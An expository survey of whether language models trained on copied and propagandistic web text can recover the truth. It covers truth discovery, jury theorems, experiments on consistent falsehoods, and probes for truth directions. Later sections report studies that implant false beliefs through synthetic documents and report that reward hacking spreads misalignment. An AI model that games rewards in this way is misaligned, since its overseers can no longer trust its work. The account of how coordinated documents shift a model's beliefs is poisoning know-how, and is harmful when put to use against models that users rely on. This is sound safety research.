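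One ambiguity remains, because every product stays the same if c_1, c_2 and c_3 all change sign. The agreement rates therefore fit equally well with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the opposite answer to every question. *Embroid* (2023), which uses the same method, removes the ambiguity by assuming that every source does better than chance. That is a mild assumption for train times, but it takes for granted what needs to be shown on a topic where most authors might be repeating a falsehood.

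The method also assumes that a source errs equally often in both directions. A ministry that denies every reported accident breaks this assumption, because it errs only when the accident really happened. An older method, from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, can represent such a source because it gives each observer a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. It was developed to estimate how often different observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the correct entry. The procedure starts with a rough guess at the true entries, uses it to estimate the error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It still requires the observers to err independently.

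### What copying does

Now suppose sources 2 and 3 print the same script, which is right 60% of the time, while source 1 works alone and is right 90% of the time. Then c_1 is 0.8 and c is 0.2 for the script. Source 1 agrees with each copier on 58% of questions, an average product of 0.16, and the copiers always agree with each other, a product of 1. The formula gives

c_1² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 1 = 0.0256, so c_1 = 0.16
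c_2² = 0.16 × 1 / 0.16 = 1, so c_2 = 1

It rates the copiers at 100% and source 1 at 58%. Anyone who relies on these ratings will follow the script and be right 60% of the time, but would have been right 90% of the time by following source 1 alone.

A better formula would not help, because the three sources would show exactly the same pattern of agreement if sources 2 and 3 were independent and never wrong, and source 1 were right 58% of the time. Their answers are equally good evidence for either case.

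A fourth source that makes mistakes independently would reveal the copying. If it is right 80% of the time, the calculation with sources 1, 2 and 4 correctly estimates source 1's accuracy at 90%, while the calculation with 1, 2 and 3 still gives 58%. The conflict proves that some pair isn't independent, but not which pair. Perhaps 2 and 3 share a script, or perhaps they are both always right and 1 and 4 share their mistakes. More independent sources make the second explanation more complicated, since they would all have to share mistakes too, but only an assumption about which kind of sharing is more likely can rule it out.

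Anchors, which are questions with known answers, work much better. A script that is right 60% of the time has only a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of passing ten independent checks against them. This works if the checked questions are typical of the rest, but a source with something to hide has good reason to be accurate about things like football results and to mislead only where nobody can check.

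### Juries, crowds and language models

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, gives conditions under which larger groups make fewer errors. If each member of a group is right with the same probability above one half, independently of the others, then a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. When each member is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 65% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98%, but a vote among forty copies of one script is still right only 60% of the time because the copies all make the same errors.

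Independence can fail even when people don't copy each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who have never met can share misleading evidence, or a language and concepts that push them toward the same mistake. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that such dependence is normal in courtrooms, where every juror hears the same witnesses.

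A more realistic version of the theorem treats jurors as independent only for a given body of evidence. Under its conditions, as the group grows, its probability of being right approaches the chance that the evidence points toward the truth plus half the chance that it points neither way. If the evidence is helpful in 80% of cases, neutral in 10% and misleading in 10%, that limit is 85%.

A small amount of copying can spoil a crowd's judgement. In a classical model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, each person copies an opinion leader with some probability q and otherwise decides alone. If everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time, then each follower is right with probability 0.6 × (1 − q) when the leader is wrong. This probability falls below one half once q exceeds one sixth. Beyond that point, even a very large crowd is right only when the leader is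 right.

A language model can take this kind of vote. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a model trained on the answers of several experts who all write equally often about every question. By the mixture formula, the model reproduces the average of their answers, and an average can't score higher than the best expert. But developers can sharpen the model's output by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the model gives each answer with the probability it predicts, while near 0 it almost always gives the most probable answer, which here is the one most experts would give. The model can then score higher than every expert if their mistakes differ.

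The team tested this with chess. They trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both models reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, probably because their play was less varied.

When experts' mistakes are scattered, the correct answer can still be the most common one, even if most experts are wrong. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of facts and 100 experts who each knew 20% of them and filled in the rest at random. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. The wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, so the right one was usually the most common. If experts share a misconception or follow the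 same script, their errors concentrate on one answer and the correct answer loses this advantage.

Lowering the temperature can therefore make slant worse. In the earlier example, where 69% of the text about a claim affirmed it, a model at zero temperature would affirm it every time. Each copy of an article also counts separately toward the share of text that affirms or denies a claim.

Abreu and colleagues also show how a model can be more accurate than its sources without a vote, if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 95% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor the reverse. Each averages 72.5%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal text and the doctor 90% of the medical text, a model that imitated the mixture would be right 90.5% of the time on both subjects. If each wrote 90% of the text on the other's subject, it would be right 54.5%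 of the time. For two experts, the exact requirement is that the one who writes more about a question is, on average, more likely to answer it correctly.

That is plausible for much of the web, since botanists write more about mosses than other people do. Advertisers and ministries also write the most about their own products and policies, and they may know the most about them. But they write more when they have a larger stake in the answer, as well as when they know more, so the same weighting can favour the least candid source.

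### Finding the copiers

Computer scientists who merge conflicting databases try to work out, from the same records, which values are right, how accurate each source is, and which sources copied which others. They call this problem truth discovery.

Shared mistakes are the main clue that one source copied another. They are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, as *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) points out. Suppose a question has one right answer and ten equally tempting wrong ones, and two sources are each right 80% of the time. If they work independently, both give the right answer with probability 0.64 and the same wrong answer with probability 10 × 0.02², or 0.004. If one copies the other, these probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. A shared right answer therefore raises the odds of copying by a factor of only 1.25, while a shared wrong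 answer raises them by a factor of 50. On a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, the factor for a shared wrong answer drops to 5.

This approach seems circular, because recognising a shared mistake requires knowing the truth, and finding the truth requires knowing about the copying. The usual solution is to alternate between estimating the two, a method similar to Dawid and Skene's. *Data Fusion* (2015) reports that methods of this kind significantly improved accuracy in a case study. But if copies already outnumber everything else, the first guess will treat the script as true, and the shared mistakes will go undetected. In the example with two copiers and one independent source, a procedure that starts from a majority vote would accept the script's answers and find no mistakes in them.

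*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) mentions other limits on detecting copying. Copying from an accurate source leaves few shared mistakes to find. Several sources may also copy from one original, or from copies of it, and a method that looks only for direct copying can miss these indirect links.

Unlike a database of answers, text can reveal copying through its wording, even to someone who doesn't know what is true. Waight and colleagues found state-coordinated passages through shared runs of five words. The same test misses a script that each site has rewritten in its own words, which is now easy to do with a language model.

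### Sources that choose what to say

So far each source has had a fixed accuracy, like a faulty thermometer, but persuaders choose what to write with the reader's reaction in mind. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two main ways economists model this. In one, authors can withhold facts but can't lie, because readers could check, while in the other they can say anything.

In the first case, a source can withhold information but does not lie. For example, a mattress maker has a test score from 1 to 5, which it may publish or keep secret, and buyers know the score exists. If buyers assume a secret score is average, makers with a 4 or a 5 will publish. The secret scores are then 1, 2 and 3, so makers with a 3 gain by publishing too. This continues until buyers take silence to mean a 1. A single interested party has then revealed everything, but only because buyers were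 suspicious and knew what it wanted.

According to *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), competition between interested parties generally can't take the place of suspicion when readers are naive, but it can reduce or even eliminate the need for suspicion if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate this condition as a requirement that somebody wants the truth known, whatever it is.

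Suppose a pressure vessel bursts at a plant. The union has reason to report the postponed maintenance and the company has reason to report the disabled alarm, so someone who read both accounts would learn both facts. But if the union's safety officer and the plant manager had both signed a false inspection report, neither side would want that known, so it would stay out of the corpus however much they disagreed about the rest.

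A model that follows the weighted mix of its sources reflects what documents assert but doesn't account for what their authors leave out. Protection against one-sided omissions therefore depends on there being authors with opposing aims, and on both sides' writing reaching the corpus.

If authors can say anything, some information never reaches the text. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that when an informed sender's aims differ somewhat from the reader's, the message reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. This result holds in equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and repaired mistakes in part of the proof, and the theorem stands.

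Their standard example can be applied to a reviewer who knows a product's quality t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The reader wants to estimate t accurately, but the reviewer wants the reader's estimate to be t + 0.1. Each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between the estimate and their target. If the reader believed exact figures, the reviewer would add 0.1 to every one, and the reader would soon stop believing them.

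The reviewer can credibly send only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which lead the reader to estimates of 0.15 and 0.65. At t = 0.3, the reviewer wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so either message is equally good. The reviewer prefers the first message when t is lower and the second when it is higher. A reviewer who wanted to inflate the estimate by only 0.02 could credibly distinguish up to five levels of quality. If the reviewer wanted to inflate it by 0.25 or more, the reviews would carry no information.

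A model trained on every such review could learn to separate products below 0.3 from those above it, but it could not tell whether a product deserved 0.4 or 0.9, because no reviewer wrote anything that depended on the difference. Learning that would require other evidence, such as measured breakdown rates.

### Does web text meet the assumptions?

Web text meets these conditions best for plain facts that many unconnected people can see for themselves. For example, thousands of travellers write about what time a museum opens. They don't read each other's posts first, few of them care what the answer is, and those who get it wrong make different mistakes. The common component of such text should be recoverable, often by a simple majority vote.

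Elsewhere, independence is the assumption that fails most often. Newspapers rewrite the same agency report, students learn from the same textbook, and some sites publish scripts as instructed. AI-written pages are a newer source of dependence, since thousands of site owners may publish text from the same model, including its mistakes.

It is also unrealistic to assume that a source is equally accurate on every topic. A party newspaper may be accurate about local sport and unreliable about the opposition, so a rating based on one topic doesn't transfer to another. In principle one could estimate a separate accuracy for each topic, but many sources address only a few questions that others also answer, so there may be too little overlap to do this.

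"Better than chance" holds for most questions that people write about, but it fails for common misconceptions and in places where the state punishes people for contradicting it. In these cases we want to know the signs of the c's, but we can't infer them from agreement between sources. Relying on opposition between interested parties also fails where the state punishes contradiction, because one of the parties isn't allowed to publish.

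Part of the corpus has anchors, such as sports results, election counts, court records, experiments and mathematical proofs, that let someone check authors' claims against something besides other authors' claims. Anchors are scarcest for claims about motives, blame and secret events, the claims that persuaders care about most.

### What a network's internal representation can separate

A neural network turns text into long lists of numbers, called representations, rather than keeping a table of sources and answers. Ideally, some of these numbers would track events and others would track the writer's slant. Researchers have asked when training must produce this separation.

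Without further assumptions, a method that looks only for independent factors need not recover the original ones. Suppose an accident's severity z_1 and the writer's hostility z_2 are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Define two blends, u_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and u_2 = (z_1 − z_2)/√2. The blends are also independent and follow the same bell curves, and any text that depends on severity and hostility can be described equally well in terms of the blends. The method therefore cannot distinguish the original pair from the blended one. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that such alternatives exist for independent continuous factors in general.

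Several views of the same event can help recover what they have in common. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues showed in 2021 that if pairs of observations share some content exactly while everything else can vary between them, a network can recover the shared content. They train the network to give the same output for both members of a pair while keeping as much information as possible. This recovers the content up to a reversible recoding, which changes how the content is represented but not what it contains. The theorem also requires that the observations preserve all the underlying factors.

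Two newspapers' stories about one accident look like such a pair, but what they share may be false. If both papers call a deliberate attack an accident, that error belongs to the shared block, as in the example of the marches. A method that keeps what the two stories have in common may also discard a fact that only one paper printed, along with the slant. For example, the disabled alarm in the factory would be treated as part of the company's style.

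Recent theorems deal with next-token predictors themselves. Such a model turns the text so far, x, into a list of numbers f(x), and has another list g(y) for each possible next token y. Its prediction is

p(y | x) ∝ exp( f(x) · g(y) )

The predictions depend only on the dot product of f(x) and g(y), so they stay the same if one transforms every f(x) with an invertible matrix and makes the compensating change to every g(y). Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that two models with identical predictions must be related in this way, apart from any components of their representations that don't affect the dot product. Under suitable conditions, certain linear patterns must therefore appear in all models with the same predictions or in none. One such pattern is a flat boundary between the representations of texts for which the model would answer yes to "Is the text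 written in English?" and those for which it would answer no.

Accurate prediction doesn't determine the components of a model's internal state that have no effect on its output. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can predict the next token as well as possible while those components drift.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) comes closer to describing a separation. It assumes that hidden discrete variables, such as topic or sentiment, produce the text. Under its assumptions, a trained model's representation is approximately a linear mixture of log p(z_i | x), the log-probabilities of each hidden variable z_i's possible values given the text so far, x. If the state of the world and the identity of the source were two of those variables, someone who could undo the mixing could read each one separately.

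But p(z_i | x) reflects only what can be inferred from the text. If every author in a corpus asserts a claim exactly when the party does, "true" and "approved by the party" predict the same words, and no theorem about the model's representations can establish which of the two it has learned. The two can be distinguished only if some of the text depends on one and not the other, such as a measurement that contradicts the party line.

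## Whether training favours truth over consistent falsehood

If a model only followed the frequencies in its corpus, it would repeat any falsehood that appeared more often than the truth. Some researchers have suggested that training counteracts this, an idea we call the compression hypothesis. True statements agree with each other because they describe the same world, while mistakes tend to differ from writer to writer. For example, if a bridge opened in 1932, that date agrees with the toll records, the dated photographs and the engineer's obituary, while careless writers might give 1928, 1935 or 1942. A network has limited room to store its corpus, so it could save space by learning the one account from which all the correct statements follow.

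The minimum description length principle makes the idea precise. It judges a model M of some data D by the total

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to write down the model, and L(D | M) is the number it takes to write down the data with the model's help.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 multiplication problems, each appearing twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. A short program that applies the rules of arithmetic can produce all the right answers. If each wrong answer is chosen at random from 16 possibilities, recording them takes 4 bits each, or 4,000 bits in total. But if the wrong answers all follow one false rule, such as adding 1 to the product, a short program can produce them too.

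The hypothesis therefore predicts that a model will favour the truth over random errors, but not over a consistent set of falsehoods that is about as simple as the truth. The scripts that Chinese newspapers print are close to such a set.

The loss is lowest when a model reproduces the frequencies in its corpus, so a preference for truth could come only from the ways real networks fail to reproduce them exactly.

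### Mathematics problems with two answers

The most careful test is *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, by Konstantin Krestnikov. He trained networks from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors are random. In another, all the errors for each type of problem come from a single false rule, such as always expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

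He then measured how much probability the correct solution gets, compared with every wrong solution that his error generator could have written:

share = P(correct) / ( P(correct) + Σ_i P(wrong_i) )

Each problem has an average of 12 possible wrong solutions when errors are random, but the corpus contains only one of them. A model that only reproduces the corpus's frequencies scores exactly 50%, regardless of how many wrong solutions are possible.

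| Parameters | Share against all possible random errors | Share against the one random error in the corpus | Pairwise score, random errors | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the network puts 59.0% of the probability on the correct solution when the errors are random. A second corpus with a different generator gave 59.4%, so the preference is real but modest. The low figures for smaller networks don't mean that they favour errors. When Krestnikov trained the smallest network on a related corpus with no wrong answers, it still put only 64% of the probability on correct answers and the rest on wrong answers it had never seen.

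Against a single false rule, the correct solution has no advantage at any size. The scores fall slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions are a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. For solutions of equal length, the scores are between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Models then prefer whichever rule appears more often. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions in a corpus, the smallest network preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When it supplied 80%, the network did so in 90%. Each extra copy of a consistent falsehood therefore makes a model more likely to prefer it, and coordinated publishing supplies those copies.

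### Why the usual score exaggerates

Most studies of contradictory training text use the pairwise score, which is how often the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the one wrong answer it is compared with.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 50% probability and divides the other 50% equally among ten errors. The correct answer has 50% against 5% for each error, so the pairwise score is 100%, even though the model puts half its probability on wrong answers. For Krestnikov's largest network in this experiment, the pairwise score is 37 points above chance, but the correct answer's share is only 9 points above chance.

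People who use a model may not mind the difference. An assistant that always gives its most probable answer will be right in this example, just as a majority vote works when voters make different mistakes. The 86-million-parameter networks solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with a false rule. Random errors do less damage, but this is partly because they are spread across different wrong answers, and not because training favours the truth.

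The evidence for compression also failed because probability was split among wrong answers. The first version of Krestnikov's paper relied mainly on corpora with several false rules, where each wrong answer followed one of the rules at random. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, which Krestnikov attributed to the extra information needed to store which rule applied to which problem. But the second rule had only divided the probability of the wrong answers. The correct answers' share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

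Krestnikov also lengthened a single false rule by making it store a table of between 1 and 64 numbers. A longer rule takes more bits, so under the compression hypothesis the preference for the correct answer should grow with the table. It seemed to grow when the correct answer was compared with the one wrong answer in the corpus, rising from 55.6% to 71.8% at 86 million parameters. But it fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when the correct answer was compared with all the wrong answers that the table allowed. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that his experiments measured compression, and now presents compression only as the idea that inspired them.

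The shortest version of that rule is fully consistent, yet models still favoured the correct answer 55.6% of the time, and smaller networks did so even more often. So a model doesn't treat every consistent falsehood as equal to the truth. This version corrupts only the first multiplication in a solution and leaves the other steps correct, but nobody has shown why that should matter.

### Errors that follow a pattern

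The share did depend on whether a model could predict which error would appear. In the experiment that showed this, each wrong answer is the correct product plus an offset from a fixed list of ten. The last digit of one number in the problem selects the offset. If a last digit of 7 selects +4, then 17 × 3 becomes 55. A few of these errors would look random to a reader, but a network can learn the pattern.

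Krestnikov scored the networks on new problems, always against the same set of about 17 possible wrong answers. In networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was 54% to 57% when the errors were truly random and 43% to 45% when they followed the learnable pattern. At 474 million parameters, it fell from about 55% to about 43%. A single false rule again gave about 50%. When the offset depended on two or three digits, which made it harder to learn, the share rose back to between 48% and 49%.

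These networks still gave more probability to the correct answer than to the wrong answer that the pattern selects. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer held 65% of the probability shared between the two. Roughly a third of the total probability went to other wrong answers. Krestnikov points out that the network may simply have become less confident about the arithmetic. The two corpora also contained different problems. The safe conclusion is that a pattern in the errors is enough to remove the truth's small advantage.

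He also tried real prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia. In one corpus, he altered half of the text with fixed replacements, so that every France became Japan and every Paris became Tokyo. He tested the networks on original and altered versions of 2,000 new paragraphs, and they favoured the original 46% to 49% of the time. So the result for a consistent falsehood holds for ordinary writing as well as mathematics.

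With random replacements, the networks favoured the original about 70% of the time. This figure can't support any conclusion about truth, because a paragraph has so many possible random versions that a network matching the frequencies in its training data would favour the original in nearly every comparison.

Fixed replacements are an unusually favourable case for falsehood, because they never contradict one another and these small networks had learned nothing else about France. A ministry's lie about an accident is easier to contradict, since the corpus also contains hospital records and witnesses' posts.

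Another result suggests that such contradictions help. Krestnikov gave the false-rule problems extra steps that checked the result against another area of mathematics. The pairwise score rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest network and from 51% to 61% in the 86-million-parameter one. He didn't calculate the share for this experiment, so the true effect may be smaller.

### Truthful authors and formal writing

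Even if training does not favour truth on individual claims, a model might learn which kinds of author tend to be right. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain why models can seem to know what is true without labels. Truthful authors may share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that learns to recognise these authors can then imitate them on subjects where it has never seen a particular claim confirmed.

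To test this, the team trained a model called Alpaca on correct answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They then tested it on other questions from the set that shared no facts with the first group. Human judges rated 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32% before the training. Training on false answers lowered the share to 7%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. If Alpaca had been learning individual facts, training on one question shouldn't have helped with an unrelated one.

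However, many of the questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model could learn to say "no" instead of learning a truthful character. On a different collection of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the group that models recognise is defined by truth or by surface features that accompany truth.

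They also built an artificial corpus of arithmetic by four invented authors. In one version, two of the authors were usually right about every operation and the other two were usually wrong. In another, each author was right about different operations. In the first version, the network's internal state better predicted whether it would answer correctly. A model can therefore learn to recognise reliable authors only if the same authors are reliable on many subjects.

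Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of style directly in *Formality is Favored*. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each, giving different birthplaces, universities and employers. One biography might read like a newspaper and the other like a novel. After training on both, Llama 2 7B gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version 64% of the time. It favoured newspapers over social media 61% of the time, and correct spelling over poor spelling 60% of the time. It showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

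This preference can protect a model from careless rumours, but it offers no protection against official scripts, which are formal and well spelled.

The researchers suspected that models favour a style because texts in that style usually agree with the rest of the corpus. They tested this with two groups of invented newspapers that disagreed about facts in people's biographies. For some people, they added extra biographies that supported one group's version or the other's. When these supported one group more often, the model also favoured that group's version for the remaining people, for whom each version appeared only once. The model had no preference about the remaining people when the extra biographies supported both groups equally.

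The extra biographies were just more text, and nothing made them true. If pretraining works the same way, a model could learn to treat forty sites as reliable because they all print the same script, and then give their other claims more weight too. Such a model would have the same weakness as the statistical methods that count copies as independent confirmation.

### One hidden bit about truth

Language models may have clues to truth other than formal style. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, examines whether a network would still learn to separate true passages from false ones with every difference in style removed. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

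In the artificial corpus, each passage names two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". A hidden bit T determines whether both attributes are correct, which they are with probability ρ. Otherwise, both are random choices from a long list of A possible attributes.

Consider the cost of predicting the second attribute, once the network has memorised the correct ones:

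- A network that ignores T gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and each other attribute about (1 − ρ)/A. It pays −log ρ in a true passage and −log(1 − ρ) + log A in a false one.
- A network that knows T pays nothing in a true passage and log A in a false one.

Knowing T therefore saves −log ρ in true passages, which make up a share ρ of the corpus, and −log(1 − ρ) in the rest. The average saving is

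H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

Knowing T can save at most this much, and the saving approaches this limit as the list of attributes grows. With base-two logarithms, the limit is one bit per passage when half the passages are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The network can usually infer T from the first attribute, since a random choice from a long list is rarely correct.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. When 99% of passages were true, it first memorised the correct attributes, within about 1,000 batches of text, and kept predicting them confidently even in false passages. Only after about 7,500 batches did its internal state begin to separate true passages from false ones. At roughly the same time, it became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false statement.

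The layer adds one list of numbers for the subject to another for the attribute. If the attribute is the memorised one, parts of the two lists cancel, leaving a smaller total. The network then rescales every total to a standard size, which enlarges whatever is left after the cancellation. The signal for the next attribute therefore stands out more after a true statement, and the prediction is more confident.

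Llama 3 8B, a large model, shows a similar sensitivity. When false statements came before a sentence about which language a person speaks, it assigned the correct answer less than a quarter of the probability it assigned after true statements.

There is less evidence that real text has the required pattern. In 2,913 news articles, events were labelled "certainly false" if the article presented them as not having happened. Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But an accurate report that a strike was called off would also get the label, so this result is weak evidence that false claims cluster.

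In this experiment, "true" means the attribute that most often follows a subject in training. If most passages gave Lyon as the capital of France, the network would memorise Lyon, and its internal signal would mark Paris as false.

The errors are also random, whereas a party line is consistent. If the false passages gave each subject one fixed false attribute, a network that had memorised both versions would still save H₂(ρ) by inferring which version it was reading. But the hidden bit would only separate the party's passages from everyone else's, and nothing in the predictions would indicate which side was true.

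A developer could still use such a bit to learn that the corpus contains two incompatible accounts, and could then use an independently checked fact to decide which one to trust. Ravfogel and colleagues found one way a network can acquire such a bit, but they don't claim that large models must acquire it the same way.

### Training on thousands of consistent documents

Krestnikov's networks learned from truth and falsehood at the same time. A large model that has already trained on most of the web is harder to mislead, because it has learned many facts that a new falsehood would contradict. Safety researchers have tested how much this helps by implanting false beliefs in models, usually to study how a model behaves when it is mistaken about its situation.

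The researchers' main method is synthetic document finetuning. They have a language model write thousands of news stories, textbook chapters and research papers set in a world where some false claim is true, then train another model on these documents. "Belief" here means that the second model consistently behaves as if the claim were true.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Each took 40,000 documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims came in four kinds:

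| Kind of claim | Example | How well the belief held |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Firmly |
| Recent event that the training data contradicts | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Firmly |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Firmly in most tests |
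| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny |

The false beliefs also affected tasks that didn't ask about them directly. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature for tasks such as programming a smart oven. Most of the beliefs persisted after the model was warned that it had just been trained on something false, and after another model pointed out contradictions in a debate. Longer reasoning didn't correct them either. In one example, a model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

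The models' existing knowledge partly protected them against the obvious falsehoods. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. In general, training instilled a false claim more easily if the original model had assigned it a higher probability. In most tests, this prior probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims.

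Propaganda usually makes claims about recent events, motives and little-known places, where a false account is conceivable and the model has learned few facts that contradict it. These claims resemble the ones that Slocum and colleagues found easiest to implant.

The team also varied the documents to see which features mattered. Belief depended heavily on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly, and much less on whether they were realistic. It made no difference whether they credited the claim to real institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief in some tests, which fits the preference for formal writing. More varied documents hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but they did make it apply the claim more widely.

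Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. A propagandist can easily publish that much, but these documents made up half the text in a short final round of training, an advantage ordinary web pages don't have.

Implanting a falsehood in a model can also make it worse at judging other claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, report that models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral. The models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests stayed about the same, so ordinary benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the problem.

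The same researchers trained a model on documents about thousands of different false claims, each preceded by a short statement of the claim. They wanted it to accept any new claim placed in the same position. On simple questions, the original model treated a new false claim as its own knowledge 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

This acceptance was shallower than a belief implanted by thousands of documents about one claim. When a user challenged an answer and cited authoritative sources, the model withdrew it more often. The model also resisted claims about events after its training data ended, because its answers tended to attribute them to the prompt. Such claims, however, were among the easiest for Slocum and colleagues to implant.

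### How deep an implanted belief goes

A model may pass all these tests and still keep some trace of what it learned before. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that deciding whether a model holds an implanted belief is as hard as deciding whether any model believes anything. The model might be playing a role, or hold the belief only in certain contexts. Slocum and colleagues found a truth direction inside the network that still separated most implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, though not the most plausible falsehoods.

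Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used later training as a test. They worked with reward hacking, or earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. As with insecure code, models that learn to do this often start to misbehave in unrelated ways, but telling them during training that the hacking is acceptable can prevent the wider misbehaviour.

The researchers tried to get the same protection by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. By the usual tests, the model then held this belief, since it spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks.

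They then trained the model on programming tasks that it could cheat on. If the documents had replaced the old association between hacking and misconduct, the model should have stayed well behaved outside those tasks. Instead, it became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 in separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. An instruction to treat hacking as acceptable still worked for ordinary models.

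Documents did affect models' later behaviour when they taught something new. Models trained on texts that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views also took up those views when they later learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents add new associations more reliably than they override existing ones.

Whether reward hacking is acceptable is a value judgement, so the result may not apply to factual claims such as a baking temperature. If it does apply, a model that repeats a party line in every interview may still contain the account that the party line was meant to replace. That account would then be easier to recover than the model's answers suggest, but only if the model had learned it.

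## Looking for a common world model inside trained networks

A network computes far more about a text than its answer reveals, so an account that a party line displaced might still be recoverable from the network's internal state. So might the common component as a whole. Researchers can record every number that an open model computes while it reads a sentence, change any of them and run the model again. The hard part is identifying which numbers represent the state of the world.

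### What would count as finding it

Researchers don't agree on what a world model is. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale that Andreas proposed. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. The next is a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun. Then comes an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, which shows where they will be tomorrow. The highest level is a simulator, which can predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell knew of little evidence that language models contain simulators.

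A map would be enough to count as the common component, provided that it depends on the world and not on who is writing. That requires three things:

- The network uses one representation of a fact across sources, languages and styles.
- Where sources disagree, the representation agrees with anchors, such as measurements.
- Altering the representation changes the answers that depend on the fact.

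A network that stored each newspaper's account separately would fail the first condition. One that stored the majority's account could meet the first and third conditions and still be wrong whenever the majority is. This failure is hard to notice because the majority is right about nearly all the sentences that researchers use as tests.

### How a probe finds a truth direction

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in its input. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these lists without changing the model.

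Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard procedure. They take about 1,600 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false, and record the activations h at the last token of each sentence in a chosen layer. They subtract the average μ and fit a list of weights w so that

p(true) = σ( w · (h − μ) )

is high for true sentences and low for false ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, the truth direction, and moving along it raises the probe's score.

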